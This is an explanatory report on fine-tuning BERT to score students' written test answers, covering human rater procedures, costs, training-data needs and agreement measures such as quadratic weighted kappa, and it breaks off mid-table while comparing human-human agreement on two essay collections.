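# Automated scoring of constructed responses with fine-tuned BERT: reliability and training data per item

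## Written test answers, human raters and automated scoring

Automated scoring uses a computer program to give a written test answer the score that a trained person would have given it. A constructed response is an answer that the test taker writes, from a phrase to an essay in length, instead of choosing from options. An item is a single test question or essay prompt, and a rater is a person who scores the responses to it. Programs that imitate raters date from the 1960s. Many recent ones start from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, which developers then train further on responses that raters have already scored. These programs learn what makes an answer to an item good or bad mostly from the raters' scores.

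Raters work from a rubric, which sets out what a response must contain to earn each score. Suppose a science test has this item: "A glass of ice water stands in a warm room. After ten minutes there are drops of water on the outside of the glass. Where did the drops come from, and why did they form there?" The rubric gives one point for stating that the water was in the air and one point for explaining that the cold glass turned it from vapour into liquid.

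| Response | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Theres water in the air you cant see and when it tuches the cold glass it cools down and turns into drops." | 2 | Both points |
| "The drops came out of the air in the room." | 1 | Source of the water, no explanation |
| "The ice melted and some of the water leaked thru the glass." | 0 | A common misconception |

### How raters score

A fourth student writes only "condensation". This is the right process, but the student doesn't explain anything, so one sensible rater could give the answer 1 and another could give it 0. Much of the procedure around human scoring exists to make raters score such answers the same way.

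For the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a test given to a national sample of students, staff first print 200 sample responses to each item, according to NCES, the US government's education statistics agency. Specialists choose from these the anchor papers (examples that fix what each score means), the practice sets and the qualifying sets. Teams of 10 to 12 raters then train on one item and score every response to it before moving to the next. For long items and the more complicated short ones, each rater must first pass a test on 10 to 12 papers with known scores. Under NCES's *Qualifying Sets* (2008), the rater must match those scores exactly on 90 percent of the papers for a 2-point item, 80 percent for a 3-point item and 70 percent for items worth 4 to 6 points. A rater who falls short may get more training, score on probation or stop scoring the item.

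State tests follow a similar pattern. In Massachusetts, raters also answer the item themselves before they look at anyone else's answer, and they get two chances to qualify (Massachusetts DESE, *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*). Knowing the subject does not replace this training, according to ETS (2010), the testing organisation whose researchers wrote several of the papers below.

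Once scoring starts, NAEP supervisors re-read about 5 percent of each rater's work. A second rater also scores a random share of the responses, about 1,000 out of 20,000 on large assessments and about 500 out of 2,000 on small ones. These second scores aren't used to resolve disagreements. They are used to measure human-human agreement, the rate at which two independent raters give the same response the same score. The wording of the rubric has a large effect on that rate. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes a rubric that asked for a "thorough and accurate explanation" with at least two supporting details. The revised version asked for the required concept and two supporting details, and edits of this type raised rater agreement by up to 30 percent.

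When two raters disagree, a third rater or a supervisor can decide. For training a machine, a response counts as double-scored when two raters have scored it independently and someone has resolved any difference between them. A single-scored response has only one rater's judgement, including any mistakes. States commonly send only 10 to 20 percent of responses to a second rater. In *The Quest for Consistency*, Palermo objects to having supervisors resolve disagreements only within that sample, because some students then get a more careful score than others. In Palermo's example, two students write answers of similar quality. One answer falls in the second-read sample, receives a 0 and a 1, and ends with a 1 after review. The other is read once and gets a 0. Palermo would rather have programmes resolve every response or none, and check raters by giving them some responses that experts have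 already scored, mixed in with the rest.

All of these safeguards take rater time. In 2022, NAEP's 128 mathematics raters scored about 2.06 million responses to 282 items in a little over five weeks, or roughly 16,000 responses each. Stuart Kahl, then president of a test contractor, told Education Week (2010) that a short response with four possible scores might take a minute to score and an extended task up to an hour, and that raters earned $12 to $15 an hour. At those rates, a one-minute response costs 20 to 25 cents in wages, so a single reading of ten such responses from each of half a million students would cost $1 million to $1.25 million, before training, supervision or second readings. Costs rise further when a state asks for more writing. Texas redesigned its test in 2023 to include six to seven times as many constructed responses, and The Austin Chronicle reported that scoring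 them all by hand would have cost up to $20 million more a year.

Machine scoring is cheaper than human scoring at this scale, but the savings depend on volume. For long essays in a state that tests 1.5 to 3 million students, the consultancy Assessment Solutions Group estimated that human scoring costs $1.51 to $2.08 per student and machine scoring costs $0.41 to $0.86, according to Education Week (2014).

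### Short answers and essays

An answer to the condensation item and an essay on school uniforms are both constructed responses, but raters look for different things in them. Riordan, Horbach and colleagues (2017), in *Investigating neural architectures for short answer scoring*, compared the rubrics of two public collections and found three main differences. Essays average between about 100 and 600 words and punctuation marks, and short answers average from a few to almost 60. Essay items ask for persuasion, narrative or a discussion of a source text, while short-answer items come mostly from science, mathematics and reading comprehension. Short-answer rubrics cover only content, while essay rubrics also cover writing quality, including organisation, style, grammar and spelling.

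Riordan and colleagues reproduce a response that shows how strictly raters apply that last rule. The item asks what else a reader would need to know to repeat an experiment on acid rain. The student wrote "vineager" and "contaneir" and received all 3 points.

The length of a response doesn't always show which kind of scoring applies. Madnani, Loukina and Cahill (2017), in *A Large Scale Quantitative Exploration of Modeling Strategies for Content Scoring*, prefer the name "content scoring" because some responses that raters judge on content alone run to a few hundred words. One model can serve many essay items, since good organisation looks much the same in an essay on uniforms and an essay on zoos. Content scoring generally needs a separate model for each item, because the criteria for a correct account of condensation don't apply to a question about electric circuits.

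### Engines before BERT

Ellis Page, an American educational psychologist, began work on Project Essay Grade in the mid-1960s. Page accepted that a computer could not observe the qualities a teacher cares about, such as fluency or diction, which Page called "trins" (for intrinsic). It could count things that tend to accompany them, which Page called "proxes" (for approximations): the length of the essay, its punctuation, the proportion of uncommon words. The program measured the proxes in a set of essays that people had graded. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, then found the weights that best reproduced the human grades in a formula of the form

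predicted score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ,

where each x is a prox and each b its weight. To score a new essay, the program measured its proxes and applied the same weights. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) puts the correlation of the early system's scores with those of raters at 0.71 to 0.78, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In a 1990s trial that Education Week (1995) described, Page's team had 1,314 essays with at least two human ratings each and tuned the program on 1,014 of them. Raters tend to give longer essays higher scores, so length made a useful prox. It is also something a student can increase without writing any better.

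Later engines kept this design and improved the measurements. ETS's e-rater, in operation since 1999, combined features for grammar, usage, style and organisation in a regression. An early version had 57 features and used 260 to 915 scored responses per item, according to *Automated Essay Scoring Using Transformer Models* (2021). The Intelligent Essay Assessor, from the same period, instead compared each new essay with essays that people had already scored. It used latent semantic analysis, a technique that places texts close together when they use related words.

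For content scoring, developers replaced a few dozen measurements with tens of thousands of yes-or-no features. Madnani and colleagues used about 46,000 per item on average, recording which words, word pairs, short character strings and grammatical links between words each response contained, and roughly how long it was. The character strings let "temprature increase" earn credit where the rubric requires "temperature increased". But in the condensation item, "Vapour condensed on the chilled surface" shares hardly a word with the 2-point response in the table. Unless raters have scored something similar, such a model has almost no basis for giving it full marks, and collecting enough phrasings takes a great many scored responses. Much of BERT's appeal here is that a model already trained on large amounts of ordinary text might need fewer.

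### Training, validation and test sets

A developer divides the scored responses to an item into three sets. The program adjusts its weights using the training set. The developer uses the validation set (called the development set in some papers) to choose among versions of the model, for instance to decide how long to train it. The developer keeps the test set aside until those choices are final, and agreement with raters on it is the figure to report. If a developer tries fifty versions and reports the one that did best on the test set, that version's result is partly due to luck.

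Riordan and colleagues followed this order on ten short-answer items, with an average of 1,363 training, 341 validation and 522 test responses per item. They chose their settings on the validation set, then retrained on the training and validation responses together before testing. Madnani and colleagues instead used cross-validation, splitting each item's responses into five parts and using each part once as the test set. When a paper states that a model needed 1,000 scored responses, it helps to check whether the number covers all three sets or only the training set, since people have to score them all.

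Most engines repeat this process for each item, producing an item-specific model trained only on responses to that item. The alternative is a pooled model, trained on responses to many items. Some pooled systems compare each response with a reference answer written by the item's author, so they do not need many scored examples of every item. Madnani and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on student responses often did better than such comparisons when enough scored responses were available.

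### The public collections

Testing companies rarely release student work, so researchers reuse a few public collections. Two come from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a pair of competitions that the Hewlett Foundation sponsored in 2012. The ASAP essays are about 13,000 scored responses to eight items. On four of these items, raters judged mainly content, so "essay scoring" results on this collection partly reflect content scoring. The ASAP short answers cover ten items in science, biology and English from high school tests in three states. *Contrasting State-of-the-Art in the Machine Scoring of Short-Form Constructed Responses* (2015) reports 25,683 responses, with at least 2,130 for every item. Two raters scored each response, but Riordan and colleagues followed the competition's guidelines and used only the first rater's score, so they in effect trained their models on single-scored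 data.

The Student Response Analysis corpus, by contrast, has many items and few responses to each. *SemEval-2013 Task 7* (Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues, 2013) describes its two parts: Beetle, from students' sessions with a tutoring program on basic electricity, and SciEntsBank, from school science assessments. Each response has one of five labels instead of a point score: correct, partially correct but incomplete, contradictory, irrelevant, or outside the subject. The corpus has separate test sets for new responses to items in the training data, for items not in the training data and, in SciEntsBank, for science topics not in the training data. Researchers therefore usually use it to test whether a pooled model can score an item without any scored responses to it.

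| Collection | Items | Scored responses per item |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP essays | 8 | about 1,600 to 1,800 for seven items, just over 700 for one |
| ASAP short answers | 10 | about 2,200 on average in the version Riordan and colleagues used |
| Student Response Analysis, Beetle | 56, of which 47 in training | about 84 for training and validation |
| Student Response Analysis, SciEntsBank | 197, of which 135 in training | about 37 for training and validation |

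### How many responses people must score first

Texas built its engine on 3,000 responses that had gone through two rounds of human scoring, The Texas Tribune (2024) reported. Massachusetts speaks of thousands of essays. Whether numbers like these are affordable depends on how many students answer the item, and a rough calculation gives the scale. Let N be the number of responses to an item and n the number that two raters score in order to build and test the model. Let m be the share of the remaining responses that people also read, as a check on the machine. People then perform 2n + m(N − n) readings, plus a few to resolve disagreements. Scoring every response once by hand takes N readings. The machine saves labour only if

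N > n(2 − m)/(1 − m).

With a 10 percent check, automated scoring saves readings only when an item attracts more than about 2.1 times n responses, where n is the number that must be double-scored. That threshold is about 6,300 responses if n is 3,000 and about 1,060 if n is 500.

The threshold is higher in practice, because a testing programme also pays to set up, validate and run the engine. According to the National Academies' *A Pragmatic Future for NAEP* (2022), automated scoring typically starts to save money at around 30,000 responses per item. A NAEP item draws 2,000 to 30,000 responses each time the test runs and four times that over its normal life, so the panel expected savings of only about $1.25 million a year, or 0.7 percent of NAEP's budget, after an initial investment of $2.5 million.

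A better model might reduce n, the number of responses people must score for each item, but it would not reduce set-up fees. For all but the largest testing programmes, the practical question is how few responses people can score before the machine's scores start to diverge from theirs.

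## How BERT is fine-tuned to score answers

A BERT scorer has two parts. The large part, which Google supplies already trained on ordinary text, turns a response into a list of 768 numbers. The small part turns those numbers into a score, and its weights start out random. Fine-tuning trains both parts on scored responses.

### From text to numbers

BERT first splits a response into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. "Water" is one token. The misspelling "tuches" isn't in the vocabulary, so BERT breaks it into shorter pieces that are. BERT also puts a special marker in front of the first token.

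Each token then becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers that encodes the token's identity and its position in the response. Twelve layers revise these vectors one after another. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token's vector using the vectors of all the tokens before and after it, so "drops" gets a different vector in "drops of water" than in "the temperature drops". After the last layer, the vector of the opening marker serves as a summary of the whole response. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes this base version, which has about 110 million adjustable weights, and a large version with 24 layers and 340 million weights.

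Pre-training gave those weights their starting values. Google used about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, hid 15 percent of the tokens, and trained the model to predict them from the words on either side. In "water vapour turned to liquid when it touched the cold ___", the model predicts the missing word better if its weights reflect what vapour does and what kind of thing can be cold. The original text contains the right answer, so no rater has to supply it. Google also trained the model to predict whether one passage followed another in the source text. But Devlin and colleagues note that the summary vector doesn't represent a sentence meaningfully until someone fine-tunes the model.

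### From numbers to a score

For an item with three possible scores, the developer adds an output layer with three outputs. Each output is a weighted sum of the 768 numbers, so the layer has 3 × 768 = 2,304 new weights. A function called softmax turns the outputs z into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁) + exp(z₂)).

Suppose a student answers the condensation item with "Vapour condensed on the chilled surface", and the three outputs are −0.5, 1.0 and 2.0.

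| Score | Output z | exp(z) | Probability | Loss if the rater gave this score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 2.87 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.25 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.69 | 0.37 |

The model predicts a score of 2 and assigns it a probability of 0.69. Raters may agree with such predictions more or less often than 69 percent of the time, but testing programmes can still use the probability to pick out doubtful responses for people to score.

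The last column is the cross-entropy loss, which training aims to reduce. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's score. A model that gave each score a probability of one third would have a loss of 1.10 on every response. If the rater gave this response a 2, the loss falls when the output for 2 rises and the other two fall. The three adjustments are proportional to the model's errors: 0.31 up for score 2, 0.25 down for score 1 and 0.06 down for score 0. The program then works backwards through the twelve layers to calculate how each weight contributed to the error, and changes each one slightly.

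### Epochs, learning rate and early stopping

The program updates the weights after each small batch of responses, commonly 16 or 32. An epoch is one pass through the training set. With batches of 16, an epoch has 63 updates for 1,000 scored responses and four for 60.

The learning rate sets how much the weights change at each update. If it is too high, fine-tuning can erase what the model learned in pre-training, and if it is too low, the model barely changes. Devlin and colleagues tried rates from 0.00002 to 0.00005 and trained for three epochs. Developers usually raise the rate from zero over the first tenth of the updates and then lower it.

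Three epochs is often too few for scoring. Camus and Filighera, in *Investigating Transformers for Automatic Short Answer Grading*, trained large models for 24 epochs on the SciEntsBank responses, though they also saw good results with 12 or fewer. Training for too many epochs can make the model fit peculiarities of the training responses that don't carry over to new ones. Early stopping guards against this by checking the model on the validation set during training and keeping the version that did best.

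In *An empirical investigation of neural methods for content scoring of science explanations*, Riordan, Bichler and colleagues (2020) tried three learning rates for each science item, training for up to 20 epochs. They noted which epoch gave the best validation result and trained the final model for that number of epochs.

### Categories or points on a scale

The softmax method treats scores as categories with no order. In the table, when the rater's score is 2, the loss depends only on the 0.69 probability the model gave that score. The loss would still be 0.37 if the model had put 0.25 on score 0 and 0.06 on score 1 instead of the reverse, even though 0 is a worse mistake than 1.

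Regression preserves the order of the scores. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Automated Essay Scoring With Three Techniques*, rescale the raters' scores to run from 0 to 1 and train a single output to match them, with squared error as the loss. To score a new essay, they convert the output back to the original scale and round it. On the condensation item, an output of 0.62 becomes 1.24, which rounds to 1.

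When raters would split evenly between 0 and 1, as for the student who writes only "condensation", a regression model is trained toward the average, 0.5, because that minimizes the squared error. Rounding then decides the score more or less arbitrarily, whereas a softmax model could give the two scores equal probability. Regression outputs also tend to stop short of the ends of the scale. Choi and colleagues give the example of top-scoring responses that get 0.95 to 0.99 instead of 1. Rounding corrects this on a scale of 0 to 2, but on a scale of 0 to 60 an output of 0.95 means 57 points. They stretch the outputs after training, by an amount they estimate from the validation set.

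Some developers predict whether an answer meets each part of the rubric instead of predicting its total score. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) describes a system with a separate yes-or-no classifier for each rubric category of each item. The system used 20 classifiers for two biology items, all trained on the same 669 answers. For the condensation item, one classifier would check whether the answer mentions water in the air, another would check whether it mentions the cold glass turning that water to liquid, and the score would be the number of yeses.

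### Essays longer than 512 tokens

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, which is enough for short answers but not for many essays. Of the 17,307 essays used in *Empirical Comparison of Encoder-Based Language Models and Feature-Based Supervised Machine Learning Approaches* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), 2,969 (17 percent) were longer than 500 words. The share over 512 tokens is probably higher, because punctuation marks count as tokens and rare words are split into several.

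The simplest way to score an essay longer than BERT's input limit is to cut it off at the limit. The model then learns to predict the whole essay's score from its opening, so a weak conclusion can't affect the result. Other methods split the essay into chunks and combine the results, or use models such as Longformer and BigBird, which accept up to 4,096 tokens because each token attends to only some of the others. Wang and colleagues fed the vectors from several pre-trained models into a separate classifier, which scored the long essays more accurately than any single model did.

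### Scoring by similarity

The methods so far are instance-based, meaning the model predicts a score from the text of the response alone. A similarity-based method compares the response with already scored responses. Developers can do this with Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT that turns a sentence or short text into one vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.

Bexte, Horbach and Zesch (2022), in *Similarity-Based Content Scoring*, fine-tuned Sentence-BERT on pairs of answers to the same item. The target similarity was 1 if the two answers had the same human score and 0 if they didn't. Pairing produces many training examples from a small set, since 48 scored answers yield 2,256 ordered pairs. To score a new answer, the program measures its similarity to each scored answer, then assigns either the score of the most similar answer or the score whose answers are most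 similar on average.

The rules can give different scores. Suppose a new answer has similarities of 0.81 and 0.58 to two answers scored 2, and 0.72 and 0.70 to two answers scored 1. The closest answer has a 2, but the average similarity is higher for score 1 (0.71) than for score 2 (0.695), so the second rule gives the new answer a 1.

Bexte and colleagues compared the methods using quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which measures agreement with raters (1 is perfect, 0 is chance level). On the ten ASAP short-answer items, with most of the roughly 2,000 answers per item available for training, ordinary fine-tuned BERT reached 0.75, the similarity method 0.74, and a word-based model (logistic regression on words and short phrases) 0.66. The choice between the two BERT methods therefore matters little when scored answers are plentiful, though the similarity method has the practical advantage that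 a person can look up which scored answers led to a given score.

### Why a small training set can still fail

Pre-training should reduce the number of scored responses an item needs, because BERT's pre-trained vectors already place "chilled" near "cold". Fine-tuning only has to train the model on which differences in meaning earn credit under the rubric.

With very few examples, this advantage can disappear. When Bexte and colleagues cut the data to 60 scored answers per item, BERT's QWK fell to 0.37, below the similarity method's 0.44 and the word-based model's 0.50. BERT has far more weights than 60 answers can determine, so many settings of the weights fit the training answers, but most don't work on new ones. At six epochs and a batch size of 16, 60 answers also allow at most 24 updates, which may be too few for training to have much effect.

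In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-large 2,100 times on four language tasks outside educational testing, changing only the random seeds. These are numbers that determine the random choices in training, in this case the starting values of the output layer and the order of the examples. On a task with 2,500 training examples, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points across runs. On a task with 67,000 examples, it was about 0.3 points. On the three smaller tasks, some runs did no better than always choosing the most common label.

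Part of the cause was that BERT's standard optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, left out a correction that keeps the first updates small. In *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that 48 percent of runs without the correction scored below 55 percent accuracy on the same sentence task, which is close to guessing. With the correction, the results varied much less. Training for longer than three epochs also helped, raising average accuracy from 52 to 67.5 percent on 1,000 examples of a harder three-way task.

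Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, then tested whether small training sets cause fine-tuning to fail. They cut three data sets to 1,000 examples each and trained with 25 seeds. After three epochs, many more runs failed than on the full data. When they trained for as many updates as the full data would have given, almost all the failures disappeared, but accuracy on new examples was still lower than with the full data. Whether training succeeds therefore depends largely on the number of updates, though having fewer examples still limits accuracy. They recommend 20 epochs for small data sets, with the optimiser's correction in place.

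A developer can recognise a failed fine-tuning run from its training loss. In the failed runs that Mosbach and colleagues examined, the loss stayed near 0.69, the value for a model that gives two labels equal probability regardless of the text. For three equally common scores, the corresponding loss is 1.10.

These results apply only partly to scoring. They come from BERT-large, and Mosbach and colleagues saw no such instability in BERT-base, which many scoring studies use. They also come from training sets of at least 1,000 examples, not a few dozen.

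Scoring is also difficult because scores on many items are lopsided. If 80 percent of responses to an item earn 0, a model that gives everyone a 0 matches the raters 80 percent of the time but has a QWK of zero. Models much smaller than BERT can also fail this way. Riordan, Bichler and colleagues tested a word-based regression model on a science item where about 80 percent of responses got the lowest score. The model's QWK was exactly 0, although its outputs before rounding had a correlation of 0.50 with the raters' scores. This would be expected if the outputs ranked the responses fairly well but all rounded to the same score. BERT reached a QWK of 0.42 on the item, which is better but still far too low to use.

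Even when every run succeeds, the seed can change individual students' scores. *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* (2023) points out that models with the same accuracy can make different predictions on particular examples. Two models that each match the raters on 90 percent of responses could disagree with each other on as many as 20 percent. A developer who trains only one model can't tell which scores would have changed with another seed. Zhang and colleagues advise training five or ten models and choosing among them on the validation set. They found that choosing among many more can lower accuracy on the test set, because the chosen model is increasingly likely to be one that did well on the validation examples by chance.

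### BERT against word counts in 2020

*Should You Fine-Tune BERT for Automated Essay Scoring?* (Mayfield and Black, 2020) was an early test of whether fine-tuning BERT was worth the effort. They trained separate models for five of the eight ASAP essay items, using five-fold cross-validation. Each fold had about 1,150 essays for training, 300 for validation and 360 for testing. The word-count model used single words, word pairs, parts of speech and short character strings. The table gives the average QWK over the five items and the total computing time for all five items and folds.

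| Method | Average QWK | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.76 | 111 |
| BERT without fine-tuning, plus a simple classifier | 0.69 | 224 |
| DistilBERT (a smaller BERT), fine-tuned | 0.75 | 2,080 |
| BERT, fine-tuned on a short schedule | 0.75 | 3,148 |
| BERT, fine-tuned until validation QWK fell | 0.75 | 11,519 |

Mayfield and Black found that fine-tuned BERT took roughly 30 to 100 times as long as a model based on word counts and did no better. Agreement between the human raters averaged 0.78, so there was little room for improvement. BERT did worst on the item with the longest essays, some of which exceeded its length limit and were cut short. On the short, source-based items, it began to overfit after as few as four epochs. They concluded that the extra computation was hard to justify for scoring alone, though they expected careful tuning to improve their BERT results.

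The argument about computing time is now weak, since the short schedule took about two minutes per model on a single graphics processor. The accuracy result also doesn't extend to every kind of item. At the same 2020 workshop, Riordan, Bichler and colleagues reported that BERT beat a word-based model by 0.04 to 0.07 QWK on the overall scores of four science items, with about 1,000 to 1,700 responses each. Word-based models seem better suited to scoring general writing quality than science explanations.

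Later essay experiments have searched over training settings more systematically, though a 2025 search over nine settings varied only the classifier on top of DistilBERT, not BERT's own learning rate or epochs. In that study, DistilBERT reached a mean QWK of about 0.89 on essays from a statewide test for grades 9 to 11, scored for development, organisation, language use and response to the task. Each model trained on about 2,200 essays from two grades and then scored the third. Extra pre-training on student essays gave no consistent gain. The reference scores came from the Intelligent Essay Assessor, so 0.89 measures agreement with another engine and isn't comparable with the figures in the table.

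### Newer models in place of BERT

Developers now often start from a newer pre-trained model and keep the rest of the method. Microsoft's DeBERTa gives each word two vectors, one for its content and one for its position (*Optimizing DeBERTa V3 for Accurate Automated Essay Evaluation*). *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) calls the DeBERTa series arguably the best since BERT. The same paper uses ModernBERT. Like BERT, ModernBERT learned by predicting hidden words, but its layers alternate between attending to the whole text and attending to nearby words.

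A stronger starting model can raise accuracy by a few percentage points. Camus and Filighera tested models on new responses to SciEntsBank items already in the training data. BERT-base scored 72.8 percent of the responses correctly, BERT-large 75.8 percent, and the large version of RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT, 76.7 percent.

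## How agreement between model and raters is measured

RoBERTa's 76.7 percent on SciEntsBank is its accuracy, the share of responses to which it gave the same score as the rater. Accuracy is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on how common each score is, and an error of one point lowers it as much as an error of three. Most scoring studies therefore report quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), and testing programmes also compare average scores and check how reliable the human scores are.

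### Accuracy, kappa and QWK

Suppose a rater and a machine each score the same 100 test responses to the condensation item.

| | Machine gives 0 | Machine gives 1 | Machine gives 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater gives 0 | 40 | 8 | 2 | 50 |
| Rater gives 1 | 6 | 20 | 4 | 30 |
| Rater gives 2 | 1 | 5 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 47 | 33 | 20 | 100 |

The two agree on the diagonal, which holds 40 + 20 + 14 = 74 responses, so accuracy is 0.74.

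Some of that agreement would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that chance alone would produce if the rater and the machine kept their totals but scored independently. Here pₑ = 0.50 × 0.47 + 0.30 × 0.33 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.374, so κ = (0.74 − 0.374) / (1 − 0.374) = 0.58. The machine achieves 58 percent of the possible improvement over chance.

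Kappa still counts every disagreement equally. QWK weights each disagreement by the square of its size. Wu, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Scalable Vocabulary Acquisition Assessment with BERT*, give the standard formula:

QWK = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (N − 1)².

Oᵢⱼ is the number of responses that got score i from the rater and j from the machine, Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance, and N is the number of possible scores. With three scores, a one-point disagreement has a weight of 0.25 and a two-point disagreement has a weight of 1. The table has 23 one-point and 3 two-point disagreements, so the weighted total is 23 × 0.25 + 3 = 8.75. The numbers expected by chance are 43.2 and 19.4, so their weighted total is 43.2 × 0.25 + 19.4 = 30.2. QWK is therefore 1 − 8.75 / 30.2 = 0.71.

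A second machine also matches the rater on 74 responses, but 13 of its 26 misses are by two points, which the weights penalize more heavily than one-point misses.

| | Machine gives 0 | Machine gives 1 | Machine gives 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater gives 0 | 40 | 2 | 8 |
| Rater gives 1 | 6 | 20 | 4 |
| Rater gives 2 | 5 | 1 | 14 |

Its accuracy is still 0.74 and its kappa still 0.58, but its QWK is only 0.51. This model is worse for students because it gives no credit to five complete answers and full credit to eight that deserve none.

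### When most responses get the same score

When 80 percent of responses earn a 0, a model that gives every response a 0 has an accuracy of 0.80. Chance agreement is also 0.80 × 1 = 0.80, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0. QWK is also 0, because the model's scores are all the same and shuffling them among the responses would not change any disagreement.

Kappa can also be low when agreement is high. Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena (2023), in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, describe two raters who score 1,000 essays and give nearly all of them a 9. They disagree on only four essays, yet QWK is about 0.49. (The paper reports 99.8 percent agreement, but its listed scores differ on four essays, which makes 99.6 percent.) QWK is low because only five essays got a score other than 9 from either rater, and the raters agreed on one of those five. The other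 995 essays contain almost no evidence that the raters can tell a good essay from a bad one.

QWK depends on where the most common score lies on the scale, as well as how common it is. In a table that Doewes and colleagues adapted from an ASAP essay item scored from 0 to 3, most of the agreement was on a score of 1 and QWK was 0.60. They then swapped two numbers on the diagonal, which moved most of the agreement to one end of the scale. QWK rose to 0.86, although the number of exact matches stayed the same. With most essays at one end, the other scores are further away on average, so the disagreements expected by chance are larger and the same errors lower QWK less.

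Easy responses can also raise QWK. Wu and colleagues started with 13,471 spoken answers from second-grade English learners asked to define a word or use it in a sentence. In about two thirds, the child said "I don't know" or nothing. Raters and models both recognise such answers easily, so Wu and colleagues removed them before measuring agreement. A reader comparing two QWK figures needs to know whether the test sets included blank and off-topic responses.

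### The standardized mean difference

A machine can rank responses well and still be too generous. The standardized mean difference (SMD) measures this:

SMD = (mean machine score − mean human score) / standard deviation of the human scores.

Some programmes divide the difference in means by a standard deviation that combines the human and machine scores. In the first table, the rater's mean is 0.70, the machine's is 0.73 and the rater's standard deviation is 0.78, so the SMD is 0.04. An SMD of 0.15 on this item would mean that the machine scored responses about 0.12 points higher than the rater on average, equivalent to giving 12 in every 100 students one extra point.

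SMD can't detect errors that cancel out. The second machine has an SMD of only 0.06 because its two-point errors in opposite directions mostly offset each other. Testing programmes also calculate SMD separately for groups of test takers, since a machine can be accurate on average but too harsh on one group.

### The usual acceptance rules

Most testing programmes judge these figures by rules from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. All three worked at ETS. As Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, summarise current practice, the rules are:

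- QWK between machine and human scores of at least 0.70;
- QWK no more than 0.10 below human-human agreement;
- SMD below 0.15.

The case for a threshold of 0.70 is that a correlation of 0.70 squares to 0.49, so the machine's scores account for about half of the variation in the human scores. The threshold is a convention about how much error to tolerate and isn't based on evidence about what happens to students when a machine falls below it. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) adds that 0.70 is also a common minimum for agreement between two raters, and that organisations have used such rules productively for years, but it states that no single threshold suits every test.

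Williamson and colleagues wrote the rules for machine scores that complement human scoring in high-stakes tests, a narrower purpose than their wide use suggests. When a rater also reads each response, the rater can offset some of the machine's mistakes. A programme that applies the same thresholds to a machine scoring alone has less protection against those mistakes.

Whether a model meets a fixed QWK threshold also depends on details unrelated to how well it scores. Doewes and colleagues trained models on six ASAP essay items, each scored by two raters, and combined the two scores by taking the higher one, the average or the sum. On one item, a model trained and tested on averages had a QWK of 0.675 and missed the threshold, while one trained and tested on sums had 0.702 and met it, although the raters' judgements were identical. Doubling every score doesn't change QWK, so the gain probably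 comes from rounding, because a sum keeps half-points that a rounded average loses. This is also one reason why QWK tends to be higher on long scales than on short ones, while exact agreement tends to be lower.

Papers often call QWK values of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". On that scale, the first machine's kappa of 0.58 is moderate and its QWK of 0.71 is substantial, though both are computed from the same 100 responses.

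### Human-human agreement as a yardstick

The second rule exists because some items are hard to score consistently. If two trained raters reach a QWK of only 0.65, it seems unreasonable to reject a machine that reaches 0.68, whereas a machine at 0.71 is clearly much worse than a person when the raters reach 0.95.

Wu and colleagues removed two words from the training data and tested their BERT-based model on children's definitions of those words. The model's quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) with each of three raters was 0.69 to 0.71, close to the usual threshold, while the raters' agreement with one another was 0.90 to 0.96.

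Human-human agreement is not a ceiling on how closely a model can agree with raters. Disagreement between two raters reflects the mistakes of both. A model trained on many raters' scores can average out some of their mistakes, and developers often compare it with the average of two raters' scores, which contains less error than either score alone.

Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, calculates how high a model's QWK can be when the test scores are averages of two raters. Let ρ₁ be the reliability of a single rater, meaning the share of the variation in that rater's scores that reflects real differences between responses. The average of two such raters has reliability ρ₂ = 2ρ₁ / (1 + ρ₁). A perfect model can then reach a QWK of about √ρ₂, and a model that makes as much error as one rater can reach about √(ρ₁ρ₂). If two raters agree with each other at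 0.79, these limits are about 0.94 and 0.83.

Uto then estimated both limits for two public essay collections, ASAP and ELLIPSE. In ELLIPSE, pairs of raters scored essays by English learners for six traits such as grammar and cohesion.

| Average QWK | ASAP essays | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| Human-human agreement | 0.754 | 0.501 |
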